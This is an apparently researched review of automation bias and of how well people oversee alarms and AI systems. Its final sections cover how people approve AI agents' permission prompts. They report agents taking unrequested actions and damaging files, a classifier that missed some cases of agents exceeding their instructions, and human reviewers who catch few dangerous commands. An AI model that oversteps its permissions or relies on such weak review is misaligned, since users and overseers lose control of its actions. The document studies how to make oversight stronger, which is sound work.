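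If people give every aid a moderate amount of influence, they should waste more of a good aid's potential than a poor one's. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% accurate. Only the two better aids improved performance. But people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid, which deserved little influence, and fell well short of the best possible with the other two. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among 127 people. Performance fell furthest short of the ideal when the task was hardest, which is when people have most to gain from help.

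Zhou's results were more favourable when the alarm was a simple yes or no. Participants' d′ was about 70% higher than the system's when the system was 70% accurate, and 11% higher when it was 90% accurate. But Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, on the grounds that he might have misunderstood the task. This removes the kind of result that would show people making classification worse. When the 90% accurate system gave graded warnings instead, participants' d′ was 1.87, compared with the system's 2.56.

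Accuracy on one task is also an incomplete measure of how well people use an aid. Schuler found that people with a second task accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats to give the other task more attention. Overruling an aid also takes time, even when the aid is wrong. In an air traffic control task in *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023), people responded more slowly when they rejected wrong advice than in comparable cases without an aid.

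### The 70% rule

Designers often cite a rule that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who took 35 comparisons of people with and without an imperfect aid from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few scored 2 or −2. A straight line through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

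Rein, Masalonis and colleagues checked the rule in *Separation Management* (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants, so a large benefit in a small study could score 0, and so they used the size of each effect instead. They also excluded several studies that lacked a suitable comparison without an aid.

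Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the estimated crossover, the reliability below which people do worse with an aid than without one, was 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. Only two of the studies found that people did worse with an aid, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

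Individual results also depart widely from the line. In one artificial search task, an aid that was right 67% of the time produced very large benefits. In a simulation of drone operation, an aid that was right 80% of the time produced none. Another flight simulation tested two aids that were each right 60% of the time. One aid's errors were all false alarms and the other's were all misses, and the aid with false alarms did much more harm.

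Part of the problem is that "reliability" here means the share of all cases classified correctly. If events are rare, this share can be high even for a detector that never sounds. Rein and colleagues found that the conflict software passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but failed if they counted none. They also tried the positive predictive value (PPV), but found no reliable relationship between it and the benefit of an aid.

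A single cut-off could not apply to everyone, because an aid's usefulness depends on how accurate the operator already is. Wiczorek and Meyer's weaker aid was right 70% of the time and made students perform worse, but they were already right about 82% of the time without it. Someone who was right 60% of the time could have improved by copying its answers. Wickens and Colcombe put the cut-off at around 75% and add that people may keep using an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore it. Designers should therefore measure the accuracy of the operators alone, the aid alone, and the two together, at a realistic base rate.

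### When human review of AI lowers accuracy

The same comparison now matters for AI systems, since many organisations have a person approve an AI's decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

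The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but far fewer experiments studied these.

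In those experiments, review did harm when the AI was the better judge, and AI has since improved greatly, so this is now more often the case. But most of the experiments only showed people an AI's answer and let them decide, whereas an organisation can also choose which cases to send to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this choice in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions added very little benefit.

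This policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If the AI is confidently wrong about an unusual type of case, nobody will see the error, just as a reviewer of alarms never sees the detector's misses. An organisation could estimate how often this happens by having people examine a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

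Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. These included interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
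| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The procedure with AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial was designed to test whether the procedure led to substantially more interval cancers, and it did not. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises the sensitivity in the table without helping the patient.

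In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram, not only those the AI flagged, so a low AI score could not keep a mammogram from being read. The AI was used mainly to choose which mammograms would benefit most from a second reading. The trial showed that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most mammograms, at least with this system and Swedish radiologists. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

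### Searching every flagged bag

Airports face a similar choice. They can let the screener clear a flagged bag from its image, which is called on-screen alarm resolution, or automatically send every flagged bag to secondary screening. If screeners also still examine the images of unflagged bags, automatic referral means that a bag is searched when either the screener or the detector flags it.

Huegli and colleagues recommend referral, although all the screeners in their experiment used on-screen resolution. How much referral might help depends on which bombs the screeners missed. Of every 100 bombs, the detector marked 75 and the screeners found about 92. If the screeners never dismissed a correct frame, they found 17 of the 25 unmarked bombs, and referral would add nothing. If they found all 25 unmarked bombs, they dismissed 8 correct frames, and referral could recover all 8. If they found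 marked and unmarked bombs equally often, referral would raise the total from 92 to 98. The true gain is probably fewer than 6 extra bombs per 100, because a frame makes a bomb easier to notice.

The drawback of referral is more searches. At the experiment's 7% false alarm rate, it would send about 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags to secondary screening, in addition to any that screeners flagged themselves. Searching those 70 bags would take three and a half hours at three minutes each. A detector based on computed tomography with a 5% false alarm rate would reduce this to two and a half hours. Huegli and colleagues consider the workload reasonable with such detectors and expect that airports would not need more staff.

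Referral could also reduce the harm from miscues, since finding a knife in such a bag would no longer depend only on the screener noticing it in the image. But this works only if someone opens the bag, because a test for traces of explosives wouldn't detect the knife and the bag would be cleared. Huegli and colleagues therefore want screeners to keep inspecting every image for guns, knives and bombs, even when the detector's alarm already means that the bag will be searched.

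## Changes to alarms, displays and training that have been tested

If an airport searches every flagged bag, screeners don't have to judge whether each alarm is right. Most workplaces can't respond to every alarm, so researchers have looked for ways to help operators judge them better. Earlier sections described some of these, such as letting operators check the underlying data, inserting test targets, and removing useless alarms in plants and hospitals. Others change the alarm signal, the information displayed with it, how people and machines divide the work, or the operator's incentives and training.

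### Alarms with more than one level

A simple alarm doesn't show how strong the evidence is, since a reading just over the threshold sets off the same red light as one far above it. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which use two or more thresholds to show how probable a real event is. For example, a yellow light might mean a fault is possible and a red light that it is probable. They tested their alarm on just four people, and it improved decisions only when the operator's other task was difficult.

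Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test in the simulated chemical plant. Sixty people ordered supplies while an alarm flagged 68 of every 100 containers as faulty. Half had a simple red alarm. The other half saw the same 68 alerts split into 16 red alarms and 52 yellow warnings. Only some participants in each half could check a container before deciding.

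| | Simple alarm | Red alarm | Yellow warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were real | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Followed, when nobody could check | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Followed without checking, when people could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, when people could check | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the likelihood alarm made fewer wrong decisions when they had no way to check the alarms. When they could check, both groups made far fewer mistakes and the type of alarm no longer affected accuracy. The likelihood alarm still saved time, because people followed most red alarms without checking them. People completed more orders with the likelihood alarm whether or not they could check.

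People still showed the cry-wolf effect, but now in response to the yellow light. About 15 of the 52 warnings were real. People who could not check the warnings ignored about 69% of them, and so left roughly ten of every 30 faulty containers unrepaired.

### Whether extra levels help

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested a third alert level in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. It divided the yellow warnings into 18 amber ones, half of them real, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of them real. Forty-four students used this alarm, the two-level version or a simple alarm, and none could check whether an alert was correct. Those with three alert levels made the fewest wrong decisions, and those with the simple alarm made the most. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of missed faults did not change significantly.

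On average, the students followed all 16 red alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and only one of the 34 yellow ones. Many of them in effect treated the alarm as a simple one with a threshold between yellow and amber. The same researchers therefore tested a simple alarm with roughly that threshold, so that about 69% of its alarms were real. Everyone who used it made the same number of errors, evidently because they all did exactly what the light indicated. They missed fewer faults than any other group, although their alarm missed the most faults.

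The next table shows why. It lists the estimated errors per 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, based on the average response rates in the first experiment. The estimates assume that students could not tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, and that those with the strict alarm always followed it.

| Alarm | Faults missed by the alarm | Faults left unrepaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
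| Simple, low threshold | 1 | 14 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Simple, strict threshold | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The low threshold caught nearly every fault, but students then ignored almost half of the alerts. If an unrepaired fault is ten times as bad as a needless repair, the total harm was equivalent to 90 needless repairs with the strict threshold and 162 with the low one. The low-threshold figure would have fallen to 49 if everyone had followed the alerts. An employer should therefore keep the low threshold if it can get operators to follow every alert, but might otherwise do better with a stricter one.

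These results are less certain than they look. Faults were common, and the scoring penalised both kinds of error equally, which favours a strict threshold. The two experiments may also share data, since their designs match and the original 44 students plus a new group of 15 would account for the 59 people in the later analysis. In that analysis, which used a different statistical test, the red and yellow alarm had no significant advantage over the simple one.

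Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a middle alert level for student pilots. In the experiment with the balanced aid, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels (including silence) than with two, mainly when the alerts were visual. The middle alert marked aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, close to the three-mile limit. Only about half of these were conflicts, so the alert identified difficult cases without helping pilots decide them. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a true likelihood alarm, since its levels indicated distance.

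### Showing how confident the aid is

An aid can also display its confidence in each case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

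Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases and a pilot working alone is right in 75%. Without more information, the pilot does best by always following the aid. But suppose the aid also displays its confidence, which is high in half of the cases and low in the other half, and it is right in 95% of the high-confidence cases and 65% of the low-confidence ones. The pilot can then follow the aid when its confidence is high and decide alone when it is low, which raises accuracy to 85%. The gain disappears if the pilot is also right in only 65% of the low-confidence cases, and a display that shows high confidence in wrong answers could do harm.

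Bartlett and McCarley found no such benefit when people judged coloured dots, however the display presented the strength of the aid's evidence. An important difference is that people in the dot task made one decision and moved on, whereas a pilot who responds to icing can see how the aircraft behaves and try something else. For the pilot, low confidence is therefore a useful reminder to watch for signs of a mistake.

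Telling operators the predictive values in advance requires no new display, but it seems to help less. Schuler reanalysed an experiment comparing several ways of describing an aid's accuracy and found predictive values the most informative. A new experiment then gave some students predictive values, some similar information as frequencies, and some no information. Students given either kind of information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those given none. All of them could learn from the result of each trial, so the information mostly saved time.

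Predictive values might be more useful to operators who rarely learn whether an alarm was right. But an employer can state them only if someone knows the base rate, and they become wrong when that rate changes. Manzey and colleagues' plant experiments also showed that knowing predictive values does not guarantee good decisions.

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment showed that feedback after each decision has a larger effect when the aid is good. Students who got feedback came to rely much more on a "pass" signal. When they saw one, they raised their threshold for rejecting a product by 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for students without feedback. Both groups reported about the same trust in the aid, so feedback can improve how people use an aid without increasing the trust they report. Few workplaces can provide such feedback. In baggage screening, for example, nobody knows straight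 away whether a cleared bag was harmless.

### Returning the task to the operator

If people stop watching a system because a machine is handling it, giving them the task back for a while might restore their attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the flight simulation from the earlier complacency experiments. An automatic routine monitored the engines during three half-hour sessions, but some participants took over for ten minutes in the middle of the second.

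Before the change, all the groups were poor at noticing when the routine failed. Afterwards, those who had monitored the engines themselves noticed significantly more failures than those whose routine had stayed on throughout. This worked whether the researchers returned the task to everyone in a group or only to people who had been monitoring badly. The experiment ended within the hour, so it does not show how often operators would need to take the task back.

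The drawback of manual periods is that the operator loses the machine's help. In the earlier example, the routine catches 85% of malfunctions alone and 90% together with its operator, who catches a third of those it misses. If a manual period raises that third to half, the total will rise to 92.5% once the routine is back on. But during the manual period, the operator catches only 70% of malfunctions, so the change improves detection overall only if manual periods take up less than a ninth of the time. Somewhat more manual time may be justified for practice, since operators who never do the task will be less able to take over in an emergency.

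### Why not make the machine less predictable?

In the 1993 complacency experiment, people noticed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. The variable routine alternated between catching 87.5% of malfunctions and catching 56.25%, an average of about 72%. With an operator who caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, about 95% were caught in total. A routine that always caught 87.5%, with an operator who caught a third of the rest, would reach only about 92%. In the laboratory, less reliable automation could therefore lead to more malfunctions being caught overall.

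A company would still find it hard to justify making a working system worse, partly because it would have deliberately allowed every failure the operator then missed. In this example, the variable routine is better only if the operator catches more than about 70% of the malfunctions it misses, and a tired or busy operator might not. The case is even weaker for very reliable systems. If a routine catches 99.9% of malfunctions and its owner reduces this to an average of 95%, the operator would have to catch almost 99% of the rest to make up for the change.

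Simulated failures avoid this problem if the real system keeps working and the operator can tell immediately afterwards that the failure was a test. Threat image projection uses the same approach at airports. But a test can distract the operator from a real event, so the approach suits only tasks that can be briefly interrupted.

### Deciding before seeing the aid's answer

Making people commit to an answer before they see an aid's suggestion stops them from following the aid to avoid the effort of checking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people recruited online, who decided which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some people saw an AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to either decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

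Together, these three obstacles reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but they did not eliminate the problem. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more. The staff who most need such a procedure may therefore dislike it and gain the least from it.

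A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-ray images with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first seems to have made them more attached to it.

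Such resistance can reduce accuracy when the aid is good. Suppose a radiologist initially disagrees with an AI on 20 images, of which the AI is right about 14 and the radiologist about six. If the radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 80% of these cases, about 12 of the 20 final answers are correct. If the radiologist switches in only half, ten are correct. By switching less often, the radiologist accepts fewer wrong suggestions but also rejects more right ones.

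A decide-first procedure is therefore most useful if it makes people examine the evidence more carefully, rather than just making them less willing to change their initial decision. It also takes time, and it cannot work for an alarm meant to draw attention to something the operator has not noticed.

### Holding people accountable for accuracy

Operators might check more if they expect to have to explain their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some of 181 students that they would have to justify their performance in a flight simulation. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other things, such as how fast they responded or how well they tracked a target, did not make fewer of these errors.

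In Mosier and colleagues' experiment with airline pilots, by contrast, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference, perhaps because professional pilots already have to answer for their decisions. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

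How people respond to alarms also depends on which mistakes they are held accountable for. If a hospital disciplines nurses for missed alarms but ignores the time they spend on false ones, a sensible nurse will answer every alarm and neglect other patients. Accountability for overall performance worked in the student experiment, perhaps because it gave people a reason to consider all their tasks.

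### Training with a machine that fails

Ordinary practice does not remove complacency, probably because many trainees never see the aid fail. If an aid misdiagnoses one fault in 100, a trainee who handles 50 faults has about a 60% chance of never seeing a mistake, so most trainees will finish with more reason to trust the aid than they had at the start.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 engineering students managed a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All of them learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced wrong diagnoses during training. That half later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Most still did not check all of them, and with 12 people in each group, the experiment provides little evidence on whether the training would prevent accidents.

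Telling people about automation bias can also reduce some kinds of error. When Skitka and colleagues compared students working alone with pairs, those trained about the bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. People warned about wrong advice can check advice when it appears, but omission errors happen when the automation gives no alert, so nothing reminds them of the training.

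Variable-priority training addresses attention more directly by teaching people to divide it deliberately. Trainees practise several tasks together while the instructor repeatedly changes which one matters most. Metzger and colleagues reported in a short 2000 conference paper that this training reduced complacency in the flight simulation, but larger studies would need to confirm the result.

Training that exposes people to many failures could also make them check too much. A trainee who sees the aid fail in one of every five cases may expect the same failure rate in a job where it fails in one of every 1,000.

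### How the evidence compares

The table ranks these remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve performance. The ranking is a judgement based on the number, size and realism of the experiments and whether their results agreed. The table leaves out deliberately unreliable automation, which had a large effect in the laboratory but is unsuitable for most real systems.

| Remedy | Evidence | Participants | Main drawback |
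|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Likelihood alarms | Several experiments, mostly favourable | Mostly students | People ignore low-level warnings |
| 2. Confidence for each case | Fewer stalls in a realistic simulation, no benefit in a simple task | Instructor pilots, volunteers | Confidence must match accuracy |
| 3. Feedback after each decision | Large benefit with a good aid, none with a poor one | Students | The truth is often unknown |
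| 4. Accountability for accuracy | Fewer errors in a large experiment, no effect on pilots | Students, airline pilots | Can encourage defensive decisions |
| 5. Periods of manual control | Better monitoring in one experiment | Volunteers in a simulator | Lower performance during manual periods |
| 6. Deciding first | Less acceptance of wrong advice, but also of right advice | Online volunteers, veterinary radiologists | Takes time |
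| 7. Training with failures | More checking in one small experiment | Students | May cause too much checking |
| 8. Variable-priority training | A short conference report | Volunteers in a simulator | Takes instructors' time |
| 9. Stated predictive values | Slightly faster adjustment | Students | Require a known base rate |

Researchers have tested likelihood alarms most often, but the icing experiment provides the best evidence that a remedy works for professionals. None of these experiments followed people beyond a few sessions. An operator who checks carefully an hour after seeing an aid fail may no longer do so after six months without another failure.

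## Making a person responsible for checking an AI system

These remedies are meant to help operators use a detector well. Laws and company policies often also require a person to catch an AI system's errors, and that person may have to answer for the ones they miss.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must allow them to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Article 26 requires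 the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, an organisation may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because pairs of students in Skitka's study, who monitored together, made about as many errors as students working alone. Even when checking separately, two people who compare the same pair of blurred photographs may still make the same mistake.

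On automation bias, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. Awareness did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The article itself does not require anyone to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch.

None of these duties apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

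### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that make people responsible for checking algorithms. Green argued that people mostly cannot do this job, because they fail to notice algorithms' errors and often override correct advice. The policies can also make a flawed system seem acceptable, because an agency that would struggle to defend an inaccurate algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can both blame that official.

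In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company that produced it kept its method secret. The court required, among other conditions, that the score not determine the sentence. That condition protects defendants only if judges can tell when a score is wrong, which is difficult when they don't know how the software calculated it.

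Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This would prevent an agency from adding a reviewer to a system that it could not otherwise defend. However, good evidence about a new system may not exist until people have used it for a while.

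Keeping a person involved can also be useful even if review does little for accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides correcting errors, people in this position can explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, or keep a service running when the software fails. They may also hear evidence that the software never receives, such as a claimant's statement that a record lists the wrong address.

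Many of these benefits come from having someone to appeal to, which does not require a person to approve every decision. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 1% of them are wrong. Someone who reviews them all sees one error per 100 cases. If half the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 2% of the others do, the reviewer of appeals sees about 2,480 cases, a fifth of them errors. But appeals leave the other 500 errors uncorrected, and the people who most need help may be the least able to appeal.

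### Security alerts

Companies already rely heavily on human review in computer security. Software flags activity that might be an attack, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate, a process called triage. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI in which security teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams said that they could not deal with 67% of these alerts and that 83% were false positives. These figures are staff estimates, collected by a company that sells detection software.

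At ten minutes each, 4,484 alerts would take 93 people a full eight-hour shift. Analysts therefore learn to ignore classes of alert that harmless local activity explains. If the software always flags a nightly backup as data theft, an analyst can reasonably stop opening that alert, but will then also miss a real theft that looks like the backup.

Some teams now have AI agents investigate alerts and write up their reasoning for an analyst to review, but the write-ups arrive faster than anyone can read them. Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarine crews that holds back low-value alerts when other data, such as the number of nearby vessels, suggest that the operator is busy. It would keep a record of everything it handled alone and make the operator review a sample. The system is only a design so far, and nobody knows whether such data can predict how well an operator reviews alerts.

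### How often people approve an agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks in steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, and many ask the user for permission before certain steps. A permission prompt resembles an alarm, but it usually appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything suggests that the particular action is dangerous. Its PPV is therefore the base rate of danger among actions of that type, which is usually very low.

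Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate alone does not prove that people are careless, just as a high override rate did not prove that doctors were wrong to dismiss drug warnings. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous.

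Anthropic made people responsible for checking an AI system in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also tested the same commands on a classifier, an AI model that Anthropic uses to approve or block an agent's actions automatically.

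| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or fatigue may explain this decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

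These are the best figures available on how well people check an agent's commands, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The published results omit the number of harmless commands the testers rejected. In earlier tests, Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

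Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because these are all reports of problems, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes none. Programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid less attention because of familiarity and time pressure. One said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something.

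### Better prompts and standing rules

A prompt can also leave out the reason an action is dangerous. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoices into a file and then asks permission to send it. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four types of prompt, three of which appear in the table.

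| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

If rejecting an unsafe request counts as a hit, d′ rises from about 1.3 when the prompt gives the short description to 1.8 when it states the combined effect. The fuller prompts therefore helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, and also made them slightly more suspicious. The advantage of stating the combined effect over providing a log could be due to chance, since the interval for the adjusted difference ran from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

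Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were very different, and so were the base rates of unsafe requests. People have much more reason to look closely when half the requests they see are unsafe than when they see only one unsafe request in a whole session.

Users could instead set rules in advance, which would spare them most prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 non-programmers. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. About 40% of these unrequested actions went ahead when people approved each action, 46% when an AI model reviewed them, and 60% when people had set rules for categories such as spending money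 or deleting things.

The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". The agent therefore kept asking, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, since some people may have been happy with an action they had not requested.

### Amazon's position

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on repeated human approval. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine thinks reviewers do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine compared them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms.

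This is Brandwine's expert opinion, given without data. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it, but the comparison with nurses is weaker because, in the larger of the two studies by Bonafide's group, recent useless alarms had no effect on how fast nurses responded.

Amazon prefers to hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone approved each step. Its cloud computing business, AWS, still recommends in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that a person make the final decision on high-consequence operations, such as financial transactions. AWS warns that if people must approve everything, liability shifts to reviewers who cannot do the job properly. The Next Web reports that IBM has called this "liability laundering", a criticism close to Green's objection. AWS benefits from its own advice because it sells tools for restricting what agents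 can do. But the advice also follows from the earlier arithmetic, because a reviewer who sees only high-consequence actions has more time for each and more reason to use that time.

### How far the evidence from cockpits applies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans and actions than its user can follow, so the user starts to approve them without much thought. Users who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it, much as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may reward whatever tired people find easy to approve, such as a confident summary.

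The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment supports the loss of attention within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is partly self-reported and comes mostly from people who used AI in their own work, so it does not isolate the effect of supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training problem as a potential one and report no measured case.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people may not read them. They propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with fake threat images, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. They also suggest rotating staff and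 having them regularly work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on aviation research, some of which applies well to AI agents. A user who leaves an agent running while doing other work is in much the same position as the participants in the complacency experiments, who tended to neglect the automated task for reasons unrelated to flying.

Permission prompts differ from cockpit warnings in ways that suggest people will check coding agents less well than pilots check their automation. Airline crews rarely receive a command from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, while users of coding agents can get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Pilots can compare most warnings with separate instruments, but a user may see only the proposed command and the agent's own account of it. Airline pilots are also licensed and rehearse emergencies in simulators.

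A person using an AI agent has more time to decide than a pilot, because an agent that has asked for permission waits for an answer, while an aircraft keeps flying. Programmers can also undo many changes to their code. Users lose these advantages when an agent acts without asking. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people may be unable to follow agents that work at superhuman speed, and that an emergency stop or rollback may not help after an irreversible action.

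### How much a reviewer contributes to the outcome

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If people had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and done no better than this, they would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to only 943 out of 1,053. They would also have approved each of the remaining 110.

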